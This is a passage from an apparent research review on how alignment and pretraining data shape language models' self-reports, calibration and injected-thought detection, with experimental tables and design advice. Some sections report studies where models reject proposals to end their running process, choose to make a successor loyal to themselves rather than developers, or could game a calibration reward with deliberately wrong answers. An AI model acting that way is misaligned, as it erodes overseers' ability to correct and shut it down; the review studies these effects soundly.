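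A negative score means that the judge counted detections more often in control trials, which had no injected thought, than in injection trials. One possible reason is that replies must be coherent to count. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of trials whether or not a thought was injected, and injections garble one in five replies. The judge would then count detections in 48% of injection trials and 60% of control trials, for a score of −12. A model that always answers "no" scores 0.

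### Many arms from one checkpoint

Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint for one pass over 5,000 random pairs from OLMo's own preference data. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In some conditions, they also added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy.

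| Arm | What was different | Detections minus false alarms | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | No further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Standard DPO | | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Margin loss with KL | Another loss that compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without reference | No frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | Each pair had a 50% chance of being swapped | +0.6 | 3.6% |
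| SFT on preferred answers | No rejected answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same with KL | No rejected answers, but a frozen copy | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on rejected answers | No preferred answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| Reversed DPO | Every pair swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The scores have margins of error of about 2 to 4 points, so the three successful arms are indistinguishable. SFT on the preferred answers left the score about where it started, so exposure to good answers alone does not explain the gain. SFT did no better with a KL penalty that kept the model close to the frozen copy, so the lack of that constraint does not explain its failure. DPO also kept nearly all of its gain without the constraint. The margin loss did as well as DPO, so the effect does not depend on DPO's particular formula. Macar and colleagues also applied DPO directly to the base model and got +8.4, so the effect does not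 require SFT first.

They conclude that the contrast between two answers is the main cause. This is incomplete, because the reversed arm had the same contrast and did worst. The model has to learn to favour the preferred answers in particular, and the experiment does not show what about those answers matters.

The arm with shuffled labels is a sham, meaning it gets the same training without the ingredient under test. It had the same texts, loss and number of steps as standard DPO, but no information about which answer was better. Compared with the SFT checkpoint, standard DPO gained 25.9 points and the sham gained 12.1, so nearly half of the gain required no preference information. A model can rise from −11.5 to 0 without detecting anything if it stops saying "yes". The results for the arms don't list false alarms separately, so we can't tell how far this happened in the sham arm. Only the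 remaining 13.8 points are good evidence for the effect of preferences.

The arms differ less in how often the model both detected an injection and named the right concept. SFT on preferred answers raised this rate from 1.7% to 4.6%, above the official DPO checkpoint's 3.5%. The increase is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that often answers "yes" and must then name a concept may well name the one the injection pushes it towards. The results do suggest that preference training affected when the model reports an injection more than whether it can identify the concept.

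Macar and colleagues also varied the subject matter of the pairs, which came from eight domains. Removing any one domain left a score between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual text). Removing the safety data lowered the score by only 2.9 points, so the model did not need examples of refusing dangerous requests to learn when to say "no" in this test.

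### A new ability or a reliable "no"

Preference training may have given the model the ability to detect injections. Or the model may have detected them all along, but answered "yes" so often when there was no injection that its real detections couldn't be told apart from false alarms. In that case, training only made "no" the default answer, so the real detections became visible.

A higher threshold for saying "yes" cannot by itself explain the results for Gemma, because it would have reduced detections along with false alarms. Gemma's base model had a d′ of about 0, so raising its threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1% would have cut detections to about 1% too. The finished assistant's detections stayed at 38%, which makes its d′ at least 2. Its answers therefore depend on the injection in a way that the base model's did not.

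An injection could also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, as Hahami and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. To test for this in Gemma, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two easily detected concepts, then the same difference with its sign reversed. A simple push towards "yes" would trigger a detection in only one direction, but in 23% of 1,000 pairs both directions did.

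Still, the base model may contain the information without using it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models from seven developers whether something had altered their computation. None did better than chance, but simple classifiers trained on the activity of two of the models recognised altered runs with 96% and 75% accuracy. Training may therefore teach a model to use information it already contains, rather than give it a wholly new ability or just a default "no".

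In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found such changes in other judgements. Six base models and their aligned versions judged whether negated statements were true. Classifiers could read the truth from every model's activity almost perfectly, but several base models' answers did not use it, and alignment training fixed this. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, however, alignment training made the answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. In the two models whose training stages are published, this decline happened during SFT. These judgements are about texts rather than the model itself, but they show that SFT can change how an answer draws on internal information. Its failure in OLMo may be particular to that task or data.

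Macar and colleagues found components in Gemma's finished assistant that promote the answer "no" by default and become less active when an injection disturbs earlier layers. The pattern was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that alignment training developed it. But the comparison covers everything Google did after pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that components had similarly separate roles in three other assistants, which had to say which of ten positions had received an injection, or "none". Resetting one small group of components to its undisturbed state suppressed reports, even when other components still carried information about the position.

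The finished assistant can also detect more than it normally reports. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector to improve detection, then added it to the model's activity in every trial. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 points with no false alarms. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse also raised detection considerably, with a modest rise in false alarms. One added vector is unlikely to create the ability to detect concepts. Training such a vector on OLMo's SFT checkpoint would be informative. If detection rose as much there, preference training would be unnecessary for the underlying ability, though it might still be what makes the model use that ability.

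The content of the preference pairs also affects detection. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues trained five finished assistants on sets of about 1,000 pairs, with the same settings for every set. Detection improved in all five when the pairs favoured affirming some functional counterpart of feelings over denying it, and false alarms were near zero. A model that had merely learned to claim inner states would also have claimed to notice thoughts in control trials. Pairs that favoured emotional language produced many false alarms, and pairs that favoured hedging had no effect. Alignment training may therefore both enable detection and discourage reports. Its effect on reports could explain why the signal faded before the output in the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who list alignment training as one of three untested explanations.

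### How far the OLMo result extends

In OLMo, light fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs did slightly better than the official DPO stage, so it seems a fair substitute there. It was not a fair substitute in Gemma, where Macar and colleagues trained the base model on OLMo's pairs and reached +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's released model. Most of the released model's ability must come from something their version lacked, such as other data, more training or a different method.

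The effect also depends on β, which controls how close DPO keeps the model to the frozen copy. In OLMo, the score was +5.8 at a β of 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. In Gemma, it was −4.9 at 0.1. This makes the SFT results less conclusive, because DPO also fails at some settings and each SFT arm had only one.

Other studies suggest that models outside these two families also have this ability, but they test finished models, so they cannot show where it came from. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a vision-language model raised three false alarms in 972 trials, and injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B can detect an injection without reliably naming the concept, similar to the pattern across the OLMo arms.

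The ability to reliably answer "no" when nothing was injected is less general. In the study by Zou and colleagues, the three models named the right position in 44–66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. But Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection, and in only 13% when the positions were labeled with shuffled digits. Ferrara's models, which had at most 15 billion parameters, did not detect alterations at all. Their size may not be the reason, because that study also altered other parts of the models besides injecting vectors.

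Nobody has given the OLMo arms a confidence test. DPO increased the number of confident errors in Tülu 3, so although it helps a model report injections, it could well make the model worse at judging its own answers.

### Teaching a model arbitrary first words

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary SFT can teach a model to predict its own words. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply was one of 50 arbitrary labels. They then asked the model what its first word would be, allowing only the 50 labels as answers. The training data contained no questions of this kind, and guessing would be right 2% of the time. The model had learned to give the label as its prediction.

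The arbitrary labels are a good choice because the model could not infer them from general knowledge. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues also never trained the model to predict itself. But they compared the model only before and after training. The trained model had learned to produce a certain label after a certain prompt, so it might produce that label just because the prompt appears inside another question. Naphade and colleagues describe no sham arm or control question that would rule this out.

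One control would be to ask the trained model, in the same format, what another assistant's first word would be. If it gives the trained label again, it is probably not predicting itself. Another control would be to give each prompt two labels, one for the first word and one for the second, and ask for either. A model that only repeats the start of its trained reply would fail when asked for the second word.

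### Repairing calibration after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, started with four models that preference training had left overconfident. They trained the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The table shows the calibration error.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
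|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one constant, which changes its confidence but never its choice of answer. Label smoothing trains the model towards a target slightly below certainty. Calibration-aware fine-tuning had the lowest error in every model and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. To check that this fine-tuning had not undone the preference training, Xiao, Hou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's replies to general requests from before and after it. GPT-4 chose the retrained model's replies in 46–62% of cases, depending on the model.

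Despite its name, this arm has no calibration term, because Xiao, Hou and colleagues found that adding one made little difference. Its effect comes from ordinary SFT on the correct letters, which applies the pretraining penalty to the same probabilities that the test measures. By Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, this should improve calibration.

Temperature scaling is the most informative control. It achieved 79–89% of fine-tuning's improvement in Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral, and about half in the Tülu model. Because temperature scaling cannot add knowledge, most of the damage in the first three models must have been general overconfidence that one constant can correct. The experiment does not show whether metacognitive sensitivity improved. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained on the calibration term alone, the model ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration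 error.

### Rewards with and without a calibration term

A reward for correct answers alone does nothing to discourage confident errors, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and used the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 per question by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

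Not every calibration term has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that states 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. It could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with each reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions came without the information needed to answer them.

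| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Calibration error | AUROC2, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With calibration term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward seems to have claimed close to 100% confidence almost every time. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC2 of 0.50, which are the figures in the table. The trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's because it got more answers right.

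The arms differ in more than the reward. In the calibration arm, the model reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, both in training and in the test, while the model in the correctness arm had to state a confidence only in the test. When Damani and colleagues added this reasoning to the correctness arm, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and when they removed it from the calibration arm, the error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

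The experiment could have included a sham arm to check the effect of practice. In that arm, each stated confidence would be scored against the outcome of a different, random question. The model would then score best by always stating its overall accuracy, about 62%, which would give a calibration error near 0 and an AUROC2 of 0.50, or chance level. Sham training could therefore reproduce the most striking result in the table, the low calibration error, even if the model couldn't tell which of its answers were right. The rise in AUROC2 is better evidence of self-knowledge.

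Even this rise may mostly reflect better reporting. In the correctness arm, the token probabilities of the answers separated right from wrong on HotpotQA with an AUROC2 of 0.72, slightly better than the calibration arm's stated confidence, so the information was evidently present in the model but unreported. On the other six question sets, the token probabilities reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the calibration arm, so the new reward may have improved more than reporting there.

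Later work finds the same problem but gives less reason for optimism about the remedy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), correctness-only training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 0.88 to over 0.98. Existing calibration methods reduced the overconfidence but also lowered accuracy, whereas Damani and colleagues' method lowered it by less than a point on the questions they trained for. The starting model may account for some of the difference. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the confidence values that a model already produces. A model that always states 90% or 95% never receives the higher reward for stating 40% when that would be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward by also using the confidence that a model expresses during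 its reasoning.

### What makes a good arm

Researchers have used sham rewards more often in mathematics training, and their results show how misleading an experiment without a sham can be. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers raised its accuracy on one test by 29.1 points, and rewarding it at random raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward run, one would naturally have credited the correct rewards with the whole gain. The model may have seen the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the prompt format. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo 2 models little or made them worse, so a sham result from one model is weak evidence about another.

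All arms, including the sham, should start from the same checkpoint. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, which uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. On one set of responses, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points in arithmetic and the later one gained 13.7.

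The arms should also have the same amount of data and number of steps, although this can be hard to arrange. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, DPO processed two answers for each question and SFT only one. Even with equal steps, the arms may change by different amounts, because shuffled labels pull the weights in conflicting directions. An experimenter can check this by measuring how far each arm's token probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

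Finally, testing a model on a task it was not trained on can show how specific the change is. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to rate their confidence in one answer, to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or to do both. They based the training targets on how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. In GPT-4.1-mini, training on single ratings raised AUROC2 by 0.17 on new questions of the same kinds. Accuracy did not change, because the training examples contained the model's own usual answers, right or wrong. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, and only training on both brought broader gains, so a test of the trained task alone might have wrongly suggested a general improvement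 in self-knowledge.

Testing a model on tasks that the added training didn't cover can also reveal harm. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages, but in chat messages it tended to mistake each for the other. Damani and colleagues found that a short round of SFT on 500 examples before calibration training in mathematics improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without it.

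### "Can cause" and "did cause"

An arm that beats its sham shows that an ingredient can cause an ability, at least from that checkpoint and in that amount. To say that it did so in a released model is to say that the model would have scored lower without it:

can cause: E[Y(ingredient) − Y(sham) | experimental recipe] > 0

did cause: E[Y(released recipe) − Y(released recipe without the ingredient)] > 0.

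Singh and colleagues similarly point out that studies which train models to report on themselves show what training can induce, and that the training may work by installing a task-specific mechanism. Macar and colleagues' main arms are less open to this objection because their preference pairs came from a general dataset rather than from examples of injections.

There is strong evidence that DPO caused the ability in OLMo. The score jumped during the official DPO stage. A light version of that stage, which used the same starting checkpoint and pairs from the same dataset, reproduced the jump, while the sham version did not. Completing the case would require repeating the official stage at full scale with shuffled labels, and then the reinforcement learning that followed. For Gemma, preference training has been shown to produce only 4.6 points, while the released model scored 38.2.

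Removing an ingredient can also fail to reveal its role if another does the same job. In the experiment on data domains, removing code lowered the score by 0.2 points and removing mathematics lowered it by 1.7, both within the margin of error. Yet code alone produced a score of +8.3 and mathematics alone +7.8. Each can largely replace the other, so a developer who removed only one domain at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Detecting this requires removing ingredients together as well as one by one.

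## Tracing self-knowledge to training data

Researchers can swap the examples in alignment training because there are only thousands or millions of them. Pretraining text contains trillions of tokens, and few researchers have the compute to repeat a full run to test the effect of one kind of document. Researchers mostly use methods that need less compute, from counting phrases to retraining a model for a few hundred steps. Only some of this work concerns what models report about themselves, and very little measures calibration or metacognitive sensitivity.

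### Three routes from text to self-report

The facts in training text can change a model's self-reports. If a developer adds accurate articles about Bolivian rivers, a model that was confidently wrong about them may become confidently right. Its calibration then improves because it knows more, as can happen with a larger model, not because it judges its answers better.

Training text also teaches a model when people write "I don't know", which may not be when the model itself lacks the answer. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, was 75 for invented historical events and 31 for real ones, so it had some information about what was true. But it used phrases of doubt more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than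 on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). It seems to have learned this from the classical texts, in which officials often politely call themselves too foolish to know before giving a detailed answer.

The gap between 8.3% and 3.5% is only suggestive, because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single run. Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that models don't learn to admit ignorance from language modelling alone. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion parameters, and models might learn a different habit if they were trained on text in which people express doubt only when they have reason to.

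Hedged wording in a test can change a model's calibration score without retraining. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that inserting "possibly" into test statements brought several Gemma 3 models' confidence closer to their accuracy.

The remaining route is text about AI systems. A model trained on text saying that chatbots make things up can generate the same description of itself without any information about its own record. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user who wrongly corrects them. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers matched their own behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. This fits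 with models describing themselves using general knowledge of AI assistants, but Blandfort and Pawar did not test where that knowledge came from.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, varied the training text by fine-tuning copies of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process currently running. They then asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. Before training, under 1% of responses were yes. After training, the figure was 70% for models trained to identify with their weights and zero for those trained to identify with the running process. The training also affected decisions. Models that identified with the running process rejected a proposal to end it 52 percentage points more often than before. But the dialogues contained only definitions, so there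 is no reason to think they gave the models better access to their internal states.

### Searching the training text

The simplest way to look for the source of a self-report is to count how often its wording appears in the training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) does this for statements about consciousness and feelings. It compares Pythia, whose training text (the Pile) dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, with OLMo 2, whose developers publish its data and its checkpoints after each training stage. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. Dolma is a large open collection of text that includes chatbot transcripts.

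| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | OLMo 2's SFT data | OLMo 2's preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst expected OLMo's base model to pick up the standard denial from its pretraining text, and tested this by measuring the probability of "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". The probability was 0.1% at the end of pretraining, and SFT raised it to 25%. Contrary to the prediction, the trained denial that DeTure found in many released assistants appears in this model only after SFT.

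Pretraining text had some effect. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model spoke as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, all by accident. OLMo's base model did so in 765 of a similar number of continuations, and 74% of those 765 continued a story about a chatbot. It had apparently learned how chatbots talk in stories, but not to answer as a chatbot itself.

Counts like these can't show which property of the SFT data mattered. The phrase "as an AI language model" is about 10,000 times as dense in the SFT data as in Dolma, but Dolma is about 4,000 times as large, so these rates imply roughly 700 copies in Dolma and 1,700 in the SFT data. The SFT copies also appear in the assistant's turn, and the model is trained on them at the end of its training. Any of these differences could explain the result. The comparison of base models is also confounded, because OLMo's base model is larger than Pythia's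 and was trained on far more text.

A trend in the training data can also match a change in a model without causing it. After SFT, the probability OLMo gave to sentences such as "I feel anxious today" fell relative to sentences such as "You feel anxious today". Such first-person phrases are also relatively rarer in the SFT data than in Dolma. If this difference in the data caused the change, the phrases whose relative frequency fell most should show the largest change in the model. Across the seven phrases Šekrst could check, the correlation had the opposite sign (−0.38). Seven phrases are too few to rule the explanation out, and Šekrst draws no conclusion from them.

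Someone could apply the same method to calibration by counting expressions of doubt in the text on each topic and comparing the counts with a model's confidence on that topic. However, people probably express more doubt about difficult topics, and models are less confident about those anyway. Difficulty would then confound the comparison, and counting more text would not correct for it.

### Estimating the influence of documents

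Influence estimates try to identify the training examples that made an output more likely. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, use them to study stated confidence with a method called TracVC. They ask a model a question, then ask for the probability that its answer is right. They search the training data for the ten examples that best match the words of the question and answer (content examples), and the ten that best match the request for a confidence rating and the rating given (confidence examples). The content examples should have more influence if the model's confidence depends on training data about the subject, while the confidence examples should have more if the model is imitating the way people state confidence.

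To estimate influence, Xia and colleagues use gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model would have to change to make that text more or less probable. The influence of a training example on a reply is the cosine of the angle between their gradients,

influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

where g₁ belongs to the training example and g₂ to the whole exchange, including the question, answer and confidence rating. It is 1 if the two texts pull the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Each question gives 100 pairs of one content example and one confidence example. The final score is the number of pairs in which the content example has more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence example does.

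| Instruction-tuned model | Score | Pairs won by content | Score without the confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 13B may be imitating expressions of certainty, and that larger models are no better at basing their confidence on content. The second claim rests on one 13B model and two 7B models. The effects are modest (middle column) and depend on the summary measure. In OLMo 2 13B, the confidence examples have more influence in a larger number of pairs, but the content examples have the higher average influence.

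The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. The scores hardly changed when Xia and colleagues removed the confidence rating from the exchange and recalculated them. Scores that are nearly the same without the rating probably explain little about why the model chose 0.9 rather than 0.6. They may mostly measure how similar the training examples are to the question and the request. Xia and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the method is robust.

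The search for pretraining examples used Dolma for all three models, but OLMo 2's pretraining text came mainly from another web collection, so OLMo 2 may not have been trained on some of the examples. The post-training search used the models' own data and produced the same ranking of the models.

Influence estimates depend on strong assumptions. The classic method, influence functions, estimates how giving a document slightly less weight would change the model, then extrapolates to removing the document entirely. König and colleagues explain that this works for simple models such as linear regression but not for frontier models, where a small change early in training can alter the course of the rest of the run. TracVC uses a simpler calculation on the finished model, which estimates the effect of training on the document once more. That may differ from the effect the document had a trillion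 tokens earlier. A document that the model has fully learned produces only a tiny gradient, and the cosine gives that as much weight as a large one. Such scores are useful for choosing which documents to test, but finding out what a document did requires retraining without it.

### Editing the text and retraining

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a model from scratch, but they can often afford to repeat a short stretch of pretraining. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Researchers choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, find the documents that might be responsible, and edit or replace them. They then repeat that stretch of pretraining from a saved checkpoint, keeping everything else in the original order.

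Nadkarni and colleagues applied this method to facts that OLMo 2 models learned early in pretraining, such as the capital of France. For each fact, they took the stretch of training in which the models learned it and replaced the documents that mentioned both of its terms, such as France and Paris. This affected 0.5–4.7% of documents and made the models learn fewer of the facts, but accuracy was still at least 31 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, but required replacing 17–44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the edits had not simply damaged the models.

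Exam questions often have no such pair of names, so the researchers found the documents for them by keyword search. When these documents were replaced, the 1B model's accuracy on science questions it had just learned fell from 90% to 48%, but its accuracy on MMLU questions fell only from 90% to 76%. TracVC relies on the same kind of keyword search, which evidently finds documents that matter but can miss many others.

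Nadkarni and colleagues got varying results even when they repeated a stretch of training with the same data and starting checkpoint, probably because of how the work was divided among processors. They therefore ran each condition three to five times. A change of two or three points after a single retraining run could easily be this noise.

They studied factual knowledge and gender bias, but the same method would suit self-knowledge well. A researcher could choose facts that a model learns during one stretch of training, retrain it without the relevant documents for a random half of them, and measure the probability that both versions of the model give to the correct answers. This would produce a contrast set like those of Wang and colleagues, but with a known cause for the difference in knowledge. If the version that lacks a fact is also less confident about it, its confidence reflects its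 own knowledge.

Testing how expressions of doubt in the training data affect a model requires small edits, such as deleting "it is unclear whether" from a sentence, because replacing whole documents would also remove facts. But training on text with such small edits for a few hundred steps may have no visible effect, and König and colleagues warn that continuing training from a checkpoint can produce different results from including the same text in the original run.

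### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on how text about AI systems affects models. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion of higher-quality text. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

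| Text about AI | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last two models were trained on similar amounts of synthetic text about the same situations, so each serves as a control for the other. The content of the documents must have mattered, not just their style or the fact that they were about AI. The effect of removing text about AI is harder to interpret because the filter replaced 9% of the pretraining data with repeats of other documents. Each condition also had only one run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

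These choices are partly self-description, since the models were completing text about what an AI assistant would do, but they do not show self-knowledge. Training on text about well-behaved AIs could change both what a model predicts it will do and what it does, in which case its predictions may stay as accurate as before. If the training changes only the predictions, the model describes itself as better behaved but its self-knowledge gets worse. Tice and colleagues report tests of choices, personality and general ability, but not of calibration or of whether the models predict their own behaviour. They have released the models, so others could run the two missing tests without new training. The ordinary and filtered models would be a good first pair to compare, because both score 53% on MMLU after alignment training.

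An effect on a base model may not last through later training. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary model (9% compared with 34%, with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour). But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before SFT and DPO. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that linked being an AI assistant with compassion for animals. Its advantage on their test disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The two experiments differ in the amount of text, the training method and the values involved, so they don't show what makes an effect last.

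Experiments can also vary when the text is added and how much of it there is. Tice and colleagues got most of the improvement by adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training, which greatly reduces the compute such experiments need. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a series that adds between 1 million and 1 billion tokens to the training of three base models, each followed by the same later training. For self-knowledge, a steady change in calibration across such a series would be more convincing than a single difference between two models.

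### Many experiments in one run

When a full pretraining run is necessary, several experiments can share it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and included ten experiments in the run. One experiment added texts about fictional entities to see how often a model must read a fact to learn it, and another added test answers to see how much the model would forget. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies and gave the expected results. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments.

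This works only if the experiments don't affect each other. In the notation of Bordt and Pawelczyk, Yᵢ is the outcome of experiment i, and independence requires that

Yᵢ(i alone) has the same distribution as Yᵢ(i together with any others).

Nothing guarantees this, because training on each document changes the same weights. König and colleagues call the problem "interference" and note that researchers have paid it little attention.

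Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test, run before the main training begins, for whether experiments affect one another. They take a checkpoint, train it briefly on a large amount of one experiment's data, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment shows which ones affect others. As a check, they applied the test to benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects between the ten experiments. The test could still miss effects that appear only after long training, or only when three or more experiments combine.

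None of the ten experiments concerned self-knowledge, where experiments are more likely to interfere with each other. A fictional town and a planted test answer have little in common, but a model probably uses much the same wording and internal signals to express doubt about chemistry as about history. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours. For example, adding expressions of doubt and adding articles about unreliable chatbots could both lower a model's confidence, so they should probably not share a training run.

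### A worked design for expressions of doubt

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on expressions of doubt improves a model's calibration. The researcher chooses 200 narrow topics and randomly assigns half to treatment. In documents on the treated topics, the researcher adds phrases such as "it is not certain that" to claims that the starting checkpoint tends to get wrong, without changing the facts. After training, the researcher measures the model's overconfidence on each topic, which is its average confidence minus its accuracy.

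Random assignment makes the two groups of topics exchangeable, so difficulty can't confound the comparison as it would when merely counting phrases. If overconfidence varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of

0.10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.014,

so an effect of 0.04 would be detectable. Asking more questions about each topic would help less than adding topics, because the topic is the unit that the researcher randomised.

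The model might become less overconfident by lowering its confidence about everything in the treated topics, without learning when to doubt. A second version of the text should therefore attach the same phrases to randomly chosen claims. If both versions reduce overconfidence equally but only the first raises AUROC2, the model has learned something from the placement of the phrases that it did not learn from the phrases alone. The researcher should also check that accuracy is the same with both versions, and measure token probabilities as well as stated confidence, since the treatment might change only one of them.

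The main difficulty is spillover between topics. In the following invented example, doubt about one topic makes the model more cautious about all topics, and the effect grows with the share of topics treated.

| Share of topics treated | Overconfidence, treated topics | Overconfidence, untreated topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 0.20 | |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
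| 100% | 0.04 | | |

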